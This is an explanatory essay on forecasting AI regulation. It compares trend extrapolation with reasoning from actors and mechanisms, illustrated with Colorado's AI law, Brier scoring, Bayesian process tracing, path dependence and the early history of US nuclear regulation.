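# Forecasting AI regulation from actors, mechanisms and history

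## Two ways to forecast how a technology will be regulated

Governments rarely settle the rules for a new technology in one decision. They pass a law, postpone it, rewrite it after complaints, enforce parts of it and sometimes repeal it. This whole sequence is a regulatory trajectory, and companies, investors and campaigners plan around guesses about it. Some forecasters extend a trend. Others work out which people and institutions can change the rule, what they want, and what tended to happen when similar people faced similar choices. Political scientists have long used this second kind of reasoning to explain regulation after the event. It is much less clear whether it can predict regulation, and do so better than trends.

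Colorado's AI law is a short example of a trajectory. In May 2024 the state's governor, Jared Polis, signed what the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes as the first comprehensive AI statute in any US state. To prevent discrimination, it imposed duties on companies that develop or use AI in important decisions about people, starting on 1 February 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* (2025), legislators could not agree on any substantive change in the regular session of 2025. In August they passed a short act to give themselves more time, which moved the start to 30 June 2026, according to the official fiscal note, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025). Before that date arrived, senators introduced a bill to replace the law on 1 May 2026, and Polis signed it thirteen days later. The Colorado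 General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the start of the new duties. A lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was still pending in May and could delay that date too.

A forecast of regulation can be about whether a rule passes, when it takes effect, how strict it is, or whether it lasts. Someone who correctly predicted that Colorado's 2024 AI bill would pass could still have been wrong about the other three. The start date moved twice, and the replacement law requires less. It centres on documentation, notices to consumers and a right to ask for human review, and until 2030 the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix is possible. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that Colorado never implemented the original law. Particular people were part of the reason for these changes. Senate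 Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the first one "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), and he brought more of the interested parties into drafting the second.

### Trends, and actors with mechanisms

A trend-driven scenario describes the future by extending measured or perceived trends while holding politics mostly constant. It is easy to build one from state AI legislation. MultiState's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, counts fewer than 200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2023, over 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) counts more than 1,500 in 45 states for the 2026 session. The two organisations may count differently, but the number of bills is clearly rising, and a forecaster who extended the trend would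 have expected more state AI law in 2026 than in 2025.

By mid-2026, states were passing fewer AI laws than the year before, even though the number of bills had grown. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 AI laws enacted by 1 July, down from 121 by the same date a year earlier. The number of states with at least one new AI law fell from 39 to 29. Babwah Brennen suspects that federal pressure played some part, since President Trump had ordered a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. But the evidence is thin. The states that held back did not differ much from the others by party, or in any simple way by how much federal broadband money they stood to lose. Part of the drop may be because Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, which a forecaster could have looked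 up in advance but would not have seen in the trend line.

To forecast from actors and mechanisms, the forecaster identifies the actors and venues, looks for mechanisms that have operated in earlier cases, and judges how far each has progressed. An actor is a person or organisation whose choices can change a rule, such as a ministry, court, company or campaign group. A venue is an institution with authority to decide the issue, such as a committee, agency, court or state legislature. A mechanism is a recurring causal process that links a starting condition to an outcome through identifiable steps. For example, an accident draws attention, the attention leads to hearings, and the hearings give legislators who already wanted a law an opportunity to pass one. Political scientists use process tracing, path dependence and critical junctures to identify such mechanisms.

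The difference is easiest to see when both kinds of forecaster consider whether a particular AI bill will become law within two years. One example is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff put forward at the turn of December 2026. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced AI model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists it among three serious federal proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

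Someone who forecasts from trends can point to more capable AI systems, a rising number of state bills, and stronger federal proposals. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three proposals would override stricter state laws, which they see as a large shift in what is politically acceptable. If these trends continue for two years, a federal statute looks likely, but we can't tell from the trends whether it would be this one.

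Someone who forecasts from actors looks at who must act for the bill to become law. A committee must report it, the leaders of each chamber must find floor time, both chambers must pass the same text, and the president must sign it or have his veto overridden by two-thirds of each chamber. In September 2026, AI bills were stalling at the second step. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a president opposed to regulation and a Congress without consensus. Yet Hashim and colleagues observe that the MONITOR Act would in effect write into law what the Trump administration already does with new models. The president might accept a statute that confirms a power he uses, or he might see no need for one. Any bill still pending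 when this Congress ends in early January lapses, so Schiff would have to reintroduce the act in the Congress elected in November. A forecaster in December would therefore need to revise any estimate based on who controlled the floor in September.

Suppose this forecaster puts the chance of committee approval at 50%, of passage by both chambers after that at 40%, and of signature after that at 50%. Multiplying these gives a 10% chance that the bill becomes law. This estimate will be too low if the forecaster leaves out other ways the text could become law. For example, legislators can fold a stalled text into a larger bill that has to pass.

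### Jedlička's objection to scenarios without opposition

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes the fullest recent case against trend-driven accounts of AI. It examines two scenarios from 2025, one by Kasirzadeh and one by Kulveit and colleagues, in which people gradually lose control of their societies to AI. Jedlička objects that both extrapolate existing technical, social and economic trends and take present attitudes for granted. The only feedback in either scenario makes matters worse. Nobody organises, strikes, legislates or revolts to any effect, and society slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition".

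Jedlička then supplies the missing mechanisms. People act on their interpretation of a technology, just as depositors who believe a bank is failing can make it fail. Groups that lose from AI may mobilise, and groups whose income depends on it may mobilise against them. Early choices become hard to undo, and different political systems absorb the same technology at different speeds. The expectation of very powerful AI can also cause a political break before any such AI exists, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". A prediction of unchecked AI progress might therefore prove false because people who believe it act to stop that progress. Extrapolating from past capability or past bill counts cannot capture this effect.

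The argument is persuasive about what the scenarios omit but weaker as a claim about what will happen. Jedlička cites the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, as a precedent for organised resistance, but concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Resistance that fails leaves the trend roughly where it was. He also allows that the timing of social upheaval is hard to predict, that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long period before anything interrupts them, and that his framework is not "a complete predictive model". He offers a wider set of possible futures without assigning them probabilities. The scenarios he criticises are also about catastrophe and were never meant to forecast particular laws. He thinks the scenario "AI 2027", which does include political conflict, may be closer to reality.

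Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, coded national AI strategies for eight methods of looking ahead. They found trend extrapolation in 40% of the strategies, compared with 80% for expert panels, 65% for horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of change) and 55% for scenario development. Cross-impact analysis, in which analysts estimate how one event alters the chance of another, was the least common at 20%. These figures are rough, because the paper gives its sample only as "15-20" strategies, though its table lists twenty countries, and the coders counted a method as present even where a document used it without naming it. An expert panel may also do little more than extend a trend. The scheme had no category for the analysis of actors, so the study cannot show how many governments attempt it. According to *Artificial General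 Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts about human-level AI, most methods in that field predict what AI systems will be able to do, and fewer address deployment or social change. A forecast of regulation based on them would need a separate analysis of the politics.

### What "predicts better" means

A more detailed account of the future can still be a worse forecast. To compare accounts fairly, a forecaster has to commit in advance to a probability, a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. The rule can be hard to write. Nay (2016), in *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*, describes how H.R. 3590 began as a short bill on housing tax changes for service members and ended as the 906-page Affordable Care Act. A forecast that the original bill would pass needs a rule for whether the rewritten version counts.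 Questions about how strict or durable a law will be also need precise wording. "Will Colorado's law be strict?" has no clear answer, but "will the duties in the 2024 act apply to developers on 1 February 2026?" does.

Forecasters then need a way to score their forecasts. For a yes-or-no event, they usually use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster announces p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so exaggerating or hedging makes the expected score worse.

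The last requirement is a baseline. The status quo forecast, which is that the present rule will stay as it is, is hard to beat in legislation. Of the nearly 70,000 bills that members of the US Congress introduced between 2001 and 2015, only 2,513 became law. As Nay notes, someone who predicted that every bill would fail would have been right about 96% of the time, but would have missed every bill that passed. The status quo forecast is less reliable once a law exists. In June 2024, it would have been that Colorado's act would take effect on schedule, which did not happen.

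Suppose the trend forecaster gives the MONITOR Act a 60% chance of passing, the actor forecaster gives it 10%, and the baseline is 4%, roughly the past rate for all bills.

| Forecast | Score if the bill becomes law | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Trend, 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Actors and mechanisms, 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Past rate, 4% | 0.92 | 0.002 |

If the bill fails, the baseline does better than both forecasters, though only slightly better than the actor forecaster. If it passes, the trend forecaster does by far the best, but it may have been lucky. One bill can't show which method is better, so the average score over many forecasts is a more reliable comparison.

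Nay's experiment compares such an average with models that use information about actors. A baseline that gave every bill the past enactment rate of its chamber had a mean Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.035 over 68,863 bills. Adding facts known when the bill was introduced, chiefly about its sponsor, cosponsors and committees, brought the score to 0.031, and adding the bill's text brought it to 0.029. These gains are small because almost every bill fails and the baseline already scores well, but the gains in ranking are large. Given one bill that passed and one that failed, the baseline ranked the successful bill higher 58% of the time, and the model with sponsor and committee data did so 83% of the time. The model learned correlations rather than mechanisms, so the result supports considering actors and venues but doesn't show that causal explanations involving them would improve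 forecasts further.

### The dated test and hindsight

Waiting two years for each answer is slow, so researchers test forecasts on the past. In a dated test, they choose a past date, make a forecast using only the evidence available then, and compare it with what happened. Nay trained a model on earlier Congresses, predicted the outcome of every bill in the next one, then moved forward a Congress and repeated the process, seven times in all. The model counted even a sponsor's length of service only up to the Congress being predicted. A historian can do the same for a single technology. For example, a forecast of American nuclear regulation dated 1970 may use the hearings and lawsuits of the 1960s but not the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

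The main weakness of the method is hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more predictable than it was after learning what happened. In June 2025, Colorado's failed negotiations were consistent with a delay, but also with the law taking effect on time because nobody could agree how to change it. Anyone who replays the case now will notice the failed negotiations and conclude that a delay was coming. Knowing the outcome affects which cases a researcher picks, which documents look important and which mechanism seems to have been under way. Hindsight can affect even a mechanical test, since Nay chose the model's variables in 2016, starting from a list in earlier research on Congress.

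The bias probably inflates the apparent accuracy of forecasts from actors more than that of forecasts from trends. Fitting a line to bill counts involves few choices, while forecasting from actors involves dozens, and knowing the outcome can sway each one. Nay similarly argues that explanations written after the event tend to fit their data too closely. Researchers can reduce the bias by choosing the date and the sources by a rule, including cases in which no regulation followed, and giving the trend forecaster the same evidence as the actor forecaster, but they cannot remove it because they already know the outcome.

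## How a forecast is built from actors and mechanisms

Anyone who forecasts from mechanisms has to judge whether one is already at work. Political scientists make that judgement about past events by process tracing, which tests a causal explanation of one case against evidence on each step between cause and outcome. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) calls it "the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence", meaning evidence that helps to tell one explanation from another. Nay's model of Congress learned by comparing thousands of bills, whereas process tracing checks whether the letters, dates and votes in a single case look as they should if the explanation is right.

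### Testing an explanation of one case

In August 2025, Colorado's legislators postponed the state's AI law. A researcher might suspect that companies pressured them into it. The main rival explanation is that the legislators ran out of time to agree on a better text and would have postponed the law even without that pressure.

The work begins with description. Collier advises "taking good snapshots at a series of specific moments", because nobody can trace a change without knowing what things were like before and after it. In Colorado, the researcher would establish what the sponsor, the governor and the main companies wanted in January, in May when the regular session ended, and in August. The researcher must also confirm that the supposed cause occurred, since it is easy to assume that companies applied pressure and argue only about its effects. *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the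 Social Sciences* explains that the tests can help establish that an initial event and an outcome both took place, and that the event caused the outcome.

Next, the researcher writes out the chain of events in the explanation. Companies complain to particular legislators, some of those legislators tell the sponsor they want changes, the sponsor accepts a later date, and both chambers vote for it. Each step probably left a trace. For every possible trace, the researcher asks how likely it would be to exist if the explanation is right and if the rival explanation is right.

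Collier, building on earlier work by Van Evera and Bennett, sorts the resulting tests into four types. One is the hoop test, which an explanation must pass to remain plausible. If company pressure caused the delay, companies must have contacted legislators before August. Finding no contact in the lobbying records and calendars would seriously weaken the explanation. Finding some would strengthen it only slightly, since companies contact legislators about most bills that affect them.

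Passing a smoking-gun test, by contrast, strongly supports an explanation, while failing it counts only slightly against it. An example would be finding a message in which the sponsor tells a colleague that he will accept a delay because a large employer has threatened to leave the state. Such a message would hardly exist if the explanation were wrong, but people rarely write these things down, so its absence would be weak evidence. Collier's other two types are the straw in the wind, which only slightly raises or lowers confidence, and the doubly decisive test, which confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. Doubly decisive tests are rare in social science, though several weaker tests together can come close.

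Which type of test a piece of evidence provides depends partly on the researcher's assumptions. Collier illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which the killer struck a savage blow and one suspect, Simpson, is timid. A reader who believes timid people never strike such blows will treat Simpson's manner as a failed hoop test and rule him out, while a reader who only finds it unlikely will treat it as a straw in the wind and keep him as a suspect. Political scientists can likewise disagree about whether a governor would never do something or is only unlikely to.

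### Putting numbers on the tests

Bennett once described passing a hoop test as necessary for an explanation and passing a smoking-gun test as sufficient. Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, withdrew those words as too categorical. Another explanation may fit the evidence better, some evidence is always out of reach, and researchers can misread what they have. A test therefore only raises or lowers confidence, and Bayes' theorem gives the amount. Write H for the explanation and E for the evidence:

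P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / [P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not H) × P(E | not H)]

P(H), the prior, is the researcher's confidence in the explanation before looking at the evidence. P(E | H) is the probability of finding the evidence if the explanation is true, and P(E | not H) is the probability of finding it if the explanation is false. P(H | E) is the researcher's updated confidence after seeing the evidence.

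Suppose the researcher starts with a 0.3 probability that company pressure caused the Colorado delay. The sponsor's message has a 0.2 chance of turning up if that explanation is true, ten times the 0.02 chance if it is false. Finding the message raises the probability to (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 0.06 / 0.074, or about 0.81. Searching and not finding it lowers the probability only to 0.24 / 0.926, or about 0.26.

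For the hoop test, suppose that records of early contact would turn up with probability 0.95 if the explanation is true and 0.6 if it is false. If none turn up, the probability that the explanation is true falls from 0.3 to (0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.015 / 0.295, or about 0.05. If they do turn up, it rises only to 0.40.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if true | If false | Confidence if found (from 0.3) | If not found |
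|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking gun | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

These results depend heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. Bennett's example of a smoking gun uses a false-positive rate of 0.05 instead of 0.02. With that rate, finding the sponsor's message would raise confidence from 0.3 to 0.63 instead of 0.81. Medical researchers can estimate such rates from many earlier patients, but social scientists, as Bennett concedes, often have to start with subjective guesses.

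He offers two partial remedies. The first is strong evidence, which can bring together people who started far apart. Suppose a sceptic gives an explanation a prior of 0.1 and a believer gives it 0.6. After one piece of evidence that is ten times more likely if the explanation is true, they would reach 0.53 and 0.94. After a second, independent and equally strong piece, they would reach 0.92 and 0.99. The second remedy is to use the formula backwards to check consistency. A scholar who moves from 40% to 95% confidence has implicitly judged the evidence to be just over 28 times more likely under the favoured explanation. If that judgement looks indefensible, the scholar has to lower the 95% figure.

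The calculation also guards against the common mistake of counting all evidence that fits an explanation in its favour. The failed negotiations of spring 2025 are consistent with company pressure, but they fit better with legislators running out of time. If such a failure had a probability of 0.7 under company pressure and 0.95 otherwise, observing it would lower the probability of the pressure explanation from 0.3 to 0.24. Repeated reports of the same evidence also add nothing, so five newspaper reports based on one press release should count as one.

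The formula treats the explanation as either true or false, but a delay can have more than one cause. Companies may have pressed for it while legislators were also short of time. Bennett compares this to a sneeze, which can come from a cold and an allergy at once. A researcher who suspects a mixture needs to make it a separate hypothesis with its own prior.

### Reasoning forward

A forecaster has evidence only of the steps that actors have already taken. The tests can show whether a mechanism has started, but the forecaster must estimate how likely each later step is.

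Suppose that in June 2025 a forecaster wanted to know whether Colorado would change the start date of its AI law before the law took effect on 1 February 2026. They would first list the actors, with their aims, their powers and the venues open to them. The legislature's regular session had ended in May, and the next would begin only in January, a few weeks before the deadline. Governor Polis could call a special session and choose its agenda. Rodriguez, as sponsor and majority leader, could promote or obstruct a bill in the Senate. Companies had no vote but could lobby and sue. Congress, which was debating a ban on state AI laws that summer, could make the question irrelevant. Some political scientists use a formula to calculate a bargain's outcome from the actors' positions, power and salience (how much each actor cares about the issue), but a list is enough to start with.

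The forecaster then writes down the steps that would lead to a delay. One route has four steps: Polis calls a special session, he puts the AI law on its agenda, both chambers agree on a new date, and he signs the bill. If each step has, for illustration, a probability of 0.8, the whole route has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41, so it is more likely to fail than succeed even though each step is likely.

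The multiplication is valid only if each 0.8 is the probability of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. If the forecaster instead judges each step on its own, the chance that all four happen could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. It would be 0.8 if the steps always succeed or fail together, for instance because all of them depend on whether Polis wants a delay. Small errors also compound. Four steps at 0.7 give 0.24 and four at 0.9 give 0.66, so being ten points too low or too high at each step changes the forecast a lot. Splitting the story into finer steps can also make the forecast too low, because people tend to give every step a similar number however small it is, and ten steps at 0.8 give only 0.11.

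Like the 10% estimate for the MONITOR Act, the 0.41 covers only one route to the outcome. Legislators could still have postponed the law in January, and a court or Congress could have suspended it. Suppose the January route has a 25% chance if no special session produces a delay, and a court or Congress has a 10% chance of stopping the law if the legislature does nothing. The January route then adds 0.59 × 0.25, or about 0.15, and the court or Congress route adds 0.44 × 0.10, or about 0.04, for a total of 0.60. Someone who considered only the special session would have called the delay unlikely. Forecasters who write detailed stories are especially likely to overlook other routes, because a story describes only one, and every added detail makes that route less probable.

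Finally, the forecaster lists signs to watch for, with dates. A proclamation that calls a special session and lists the AI law would complete two steps and raise the probability of the first route from 0.41 to 0.64. If the governor called no session by the end of December, that route would be ruled out, as after a failed hoop test. For signs that are not steps in a route, such as a company's public endorsement of a draft, the forecaster updates the probability with Bayes' theorem. A sign that is three times as likely to appear if a delay is coming as if it isn't would raise the probability of a delay from 0.60 to 0.82. Legislators did take the special-session route in August, but this example was built with hindsight, so it can only illustrate the arithmetic.

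*Five scenarios of the Israel‐Palestinian relationship in 2002* (Stein, Barnett and colleagues, 1998) applies this kind of reasoning to an open question. Fourteen scholars with different theoretical views met three times in 1997 and 1998 to work out where the conflict might stand four years later. They published their reasoning in advance so that they could not misremember it afterwards. Their method had seven steps, of which they had completed four by publication. Those four were identifying driving forces, elements already fixed, and critical uncertainties, and then writing scenarios with a clear plot. The remaining three were extracting early indicators for each scenario, considering the implications, and listing "wild cards" that could upset all the scenarios.

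They described possible outcomes with four yes-or-no variables: violence, a negotiated agreement, more territory for the Palestinians, and an independent state. Of the sixteen combinations, they dropped eight because nobody in the group thought any outcome would come about without significant violence, and three more that they judged too unlikely. For each of the remaining five, they wrote at least one path and the background conditions it assumed. They found four paths to a negotiated Palestinian state. Most of the group had quickly favoured that outcome at their first meeting, but their confidence in it "declined markedly" once they spelled out what it would require.

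Later events allow a rough check of the scenarios. One path to a Palestinian state ran through a Labor victory under Ehud Barak, with other conditions roughly unchanged. Barak won in 1999, but the Camp David talks failed in July 2000 and a Palestinian uprising began that September. The scenario that came closest had no agreement, no new territory, continued autonomy and more violence. It assumed, among other things, that attacks inside Israel would not become so constant that the public demanded that the army return to Palestinian areas, but in 2002 the army reoccupied most of the West Bank's cities. Because the group wrote down its assumptions, a reader can identify the one that failed. But the group gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for the exercise or compare it with a forecast that nothing would change.

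### Path dependence and the urn

Some trajectories become easier to forecast as they go on. In a path-dependent process, early steps make it increasingly hard to change course later. The idea came into political science from economics, where Paul David used it to explain the survival of the QWERTY keyboard and Brian Arthur generalised it. Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, quote Arthur's example of an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. The split is random at first, but once one side gets far enough ahead, it becomes safer to join it, and eventually everyone does. Among political scientists, Paul Pierson applied the argument to institutions, and James Mahoney observed that after actors choose one option it becomes "progressively more difficult to return" to the point at which they had several. After a regulation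 passes, companies hire compliance staff, agencies write guidance and lawyers learn the rules, which gives all of them a reason to keep it.

The Pólya urn is a simple mathematical model of a self-reinforcing process. An urn holds one red and one blue ball. Somebody draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour, then repeats this indefinitely. Each red draw makes the next red draw more likely. The share of red balls fluctuates at first and then settles at a level that varies from one run to the next. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

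Suppose the urn holds N balls and a share p of them are red. The next draw is red with probability p, which would raise the share to (pN + 1)/(N + 1). Otherwise the share falls to pN/(N + 1). The average of these two shares, weighted by their probabilities, is p, so the best estimate of the final share is always the present one. The uncertainty around that estimate changes as balls are added. The next draw contributes p(1 − p)/(N + 1)² to the variance, later draws contribute less and less, and the total is p(1 − p)/(N + 1). The standard deviation of the final share is the square root of that total.

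| Balls in the urn, half of them red | Standard deviation of the final share |
|---|---|
| 2 | 29 percentage points |
| 10 | 15 |
| 30 | 9 |
| 100 | 5 |

The chance that the leading colour keeps its lead grows in the same way. After one red draw, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, and red has a 75% chance of ending up in the majority. With seven red and three blue, the chance is 91%. With seventy red and thirty blue, it is close to certain, even though red's share is still 70%.

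The urn model gives a status quo forecast with a margin of error that shrinks over time. Late in a path-dependent process, a forecaster can predict stability with some confidence. Early on, the forecaster knows that the direction the process takes will matter for a long time, but not which direction that will be. This limits the model's use for forecasting AI law, much of which is only a few years old.

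The number of balls in a law's urn is also hard to estimate. The closest measure is how much people have invested in the law. In 2025 people had invested little in Colorado's law because it had never taken effect, so the model would have given only weak grounds for expecting it to survive unchanged.

The urn simplifies in other ways. The chance of drawing a color exactly equals its share, so an urn can settle at 37% red, whereas drivers on Arthur's island all end up on one side because the majority's advantage grows faster than its share. The urn also leaves out outside intervention, such as a new legislature repealing a law. And it counts every ball equally, although some political actors have more influence than others. This is Capoccia and Kelemen's main complaint about models taken from economics, in which the starting direction comes from "a host of small events". In the history of traffic,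 powerful people often decided which side to use. Paris adopted an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests carried it to much of Europe. A forecaster who treats early AI regulation as a series of random draws will miss the few actors who can change its direction with one decision.

An institution can survive and still change. Capoccia and Kelemen note that some scholars prefer models of gradual change, such as layering, in which legislators add new rules on top of old ones, and drift, in which a rule stays the same while its circumstances change. A forecaster who correctly predicts that a statute's text will last can therefore still be wrong about its effect.

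### Can anyone recognise a critical juncture while it is open?

If early choices matter so much, a forecaster will want to know when actors are making them. Capoccia and Kelemen define a critical juncture as a relatively short period with a "substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest". The period must be short compared with the path-dependent process it sets off, and choices must be more likely to affect the outcome than in the periods before and after.

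A critical juncture can end without change, because actors may consider several real alternatives and then restore the old arrangement. Capoccia and Kelemen call these cases near misses and criticise researchers who leave them out. Most scholars start with an institution that changed and look back for the moment when it did, so they overlook openings that closed without change. Capoccia's earlier book on Europe between the world wars avoided this by including democracies whose leaders averted a collapse. Leaving out near misses matters even more in forecasting than in history, because a forecaster who relies only on cases of successful reform will expect every crisis to lead to one and predict too much new regulation.

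Capoccia and Kelemen also propose a measure of how critical a juncture was. It first divides the increase in the outcome's probability, from P₀ to P₁, by 1 − ln P₁, so that ending close to certainty counts for more. A rise from 0.1 to 0.6 gives 0.33, and a rise from 0.9 to 0.95 gives 0.05. The measure also includes the logarithm of the ratio between how long the consequences lasted and how long the juncture lasted. They offer the formula to clarify what historians disagree about when each claims to have found the decisive moment, and do not expect anyone to calculate such scores in earnest.

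Forecasters can't calculate this score while a juncture is still open, because it depends on how long both the juncture and its aftermath last. Capoccia and Kelemen say that researchers need a "foresight" perspective to find near misses, meaning that they have to reconstruct which choices were viable at the time and what would plausibly have followed from each. A forecaster can do the same in the present by estimating the outcome under each option that a powerful actor is seriously considering and comparing the results. When Polis had Colorado's AI bill on his desk in May 2024, a forecaster might have put the chance of AI duties in force by 2027 at 70% if he signed and 20% if he vetoed. That 50-point gap would mean that his choice mattered a great deal. A year earlier he had no such bill to sign or veto, so there were no options to compare.

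This is a usable test for part of the definition, but it depends on knowing which options are really available. Capoccia and Kelemen borrow a strict rule from work on counterfactual history and count only options that the relevant actors had available, considered, and narrowly rejected. For a decision being made now, the equivalent is an option with a sponsor and a plausible majority, not one that has only been mentioned in an opinion piece. Whether the choice will be hard to reverse becomes clear only later. Colorado replaced the law within two years, so Polis's signature may have mattered less than it seemed to at the time.

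A forecaster can also go wrong by assuming that a general upheaval opens every institution to change. Critical junctures belong to particular institutions, so an election that makes federal AI law possible may leave state law as it was. Another mistake is to treat a tipping point as a critical juncture. When a cause builds up slowly until it crosses a threshold, the probability of the outcome rises steadily and no single choice has much effect. Extending a trend is a reasonable way to forecast such cases if the forecaster knows roughly where the threshold lies. Forecasting from actors is most useful when a few people can still change the outcome, which is also when it should yield the widest range of outcomes.

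### Elster's objection

The philosopher and social scientist Jon Elster wrote that mechanisms "allow us to explain, but not to predict." He described them as frequent and easily recognised causal patterns whose triggers are generally unknown or whose consequences are indeterminate. *Mechanisms, ceteris paribus laws and covering-law explanation* (Cartwright, Pemberton and Wieten, 2018) quotes the passage from his 2007 book.

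Mechanisms often come in opposed pairs. The memory of a wonderful holiday may make the present happier, because it is pleasant to remember, or duller by comparison. An observer who already knows the person's mood can explain it with whichever effect fits. Regulation has such pairs too. When one state passes an AI law, legislators elsewhere may copy it, or they may wait to see how it turns out. When an industry fears a strict law, it may fight all legislation, or it may ask for a mild law to forestall a harsher one. Because these pairs can explain either outcome after the fact, there is good reason to distrust the explanations.

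The objection is strong against anyone who claims to deduce what will happen from a mechanism, but weaker against a forecaster who offers a probability. Suppose that legislators who watch another state pass a law copy it 70% of the time and hold back 30% of the time. The forecaster still can't tell which will happen in a given state, but a forecast of 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, against 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, so knowing the proportions helps. If the two responses were equally common, the mechanism would still explain each case but wouldn't improve the forecast. A mechanism therefore helps a forecaster only if someone knows the proportions, or the conditions that change them. For most political mechanisms, nobody does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) points to a deeper limit, because philosophers now commonly use a definition that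 includes mechanisms that work only once or irregularly. A historian may identify such a mechanism correctly and leave a forecaster with no frequency to use.

Cartwright and colleagues suggest that people can make predictions with a mechanism they don't understand if they learn its markers (the visible features that distinguish systems in which it works) and what will break it. For example, a person can predict that an acorn will sprout without knowing any biology. This works best for systems that stay the same from one case to the next, as acorns do. Legislatures change their members and rules, so a marker that worked for nuclear power may not work for AI.

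Elster's account also has a problem, which Persson (2012) points out in *Mechanistic explanation in social contexts*. Elster's mechanisms fill the gap between a general law and a mere description. As researchers learn more about the causes at work in a particular problem, they may come to know too much for one of his mechanisms to apply but still too little for a law, and so be able to explain less than before. Persson regards this as a threat to Elster's theory of explanation. The paradox does not arise in forecasting, because partial knowledge of the triggers can move an estimate from 50% to 70%.

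Steven Bernstein, Richard Ned Lebow, Janice Gross Stein and Steven Weber had proposed a different response to the weakness of general laws seven years before Elster's 2007 book. Three of them had taken part in the Israeli-Palestinian exercise. *God Gave Physics the Easy Problems* (2000) argued that scholars of international relations should supplement their search for generalisations with concrete scenarios, reasoning forward from present forces along several paths. Like Elster, they had a low opinion of the existing laws. A later chapter, *Social Science as Case-Based Diagnostics* (Bernstein, Lebow and colleagues, 2007), said that five decades of well-funded work had produced very little of use, and that even the most robust generalisations, such as that neighbouring states are more likely to fight, were close to trivial and had important exceptions.

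Their proposal accommodates much of the objection. Someone who writes a scenario for each of two opposing mechanisms need not know in advance which will prevail, and can revise the forecast when early signs of one appear. The forecast is less precise, however, because five scenarios without probabilities are compatible with a great many futures.

Two decades later, Fomin, Kokarev and colleagues (2021), in *International studies in an unpredictable world*, checked whether the 2000 paper had been right about the field and whether anything had changed. They added codes to an existing database of international relations research to separate predictive generalisations from predictions about concrete situations. A growing number of articles aimed to predict something, but the proportion that made predictions about concrete situations stayed small. Fewer still described specifically how events would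 unfold or named a period in which they would happen, and most of the concrete predictions came from a niche with specialised themes. The study did not assess whether the predictions were accurate, so scenario reasoning may work better or worse than its critics suppose, and political scientists have seldom tested it.

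## Nuclear power in the United States, 1954 to 1979

By the end of 1972, the US government had forecast how much nuclear power the country would have in 2000. Opponents of nuclear power had won an important court case and were challenging government engineers in public hearings on reactor safety. December 1972 is a good date for testing forecasts made with only the information available then, because someone extending trends and someone studying actors would both have had plenty to work with. Neither could have known about the Arab oil embargo of October 1973, the break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974, or the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

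The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a federal agency that until then had mainly made nuclear weapons. For a decade most utilities held back because reactors were expensive and untried. In 1963 General Electric offered to build a plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million, accepting a loss to create a market, and Westinghouse followed with similar offers. The two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars on these contracts, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), published by the government's own nuclear regulator. But utilities began to buy, ordering four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967.

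### The AEC's forecasts

In 1962, before this boom, when the industry consisted of a few demonstration plants, the AEC projected 5 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity by 1970 and 40 GW by 1980. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor. The forecast turned out too low. *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (Buck, 1983) recounts that the AEC doubled these figures in 1967 and that orders soon overtook the new ones too.

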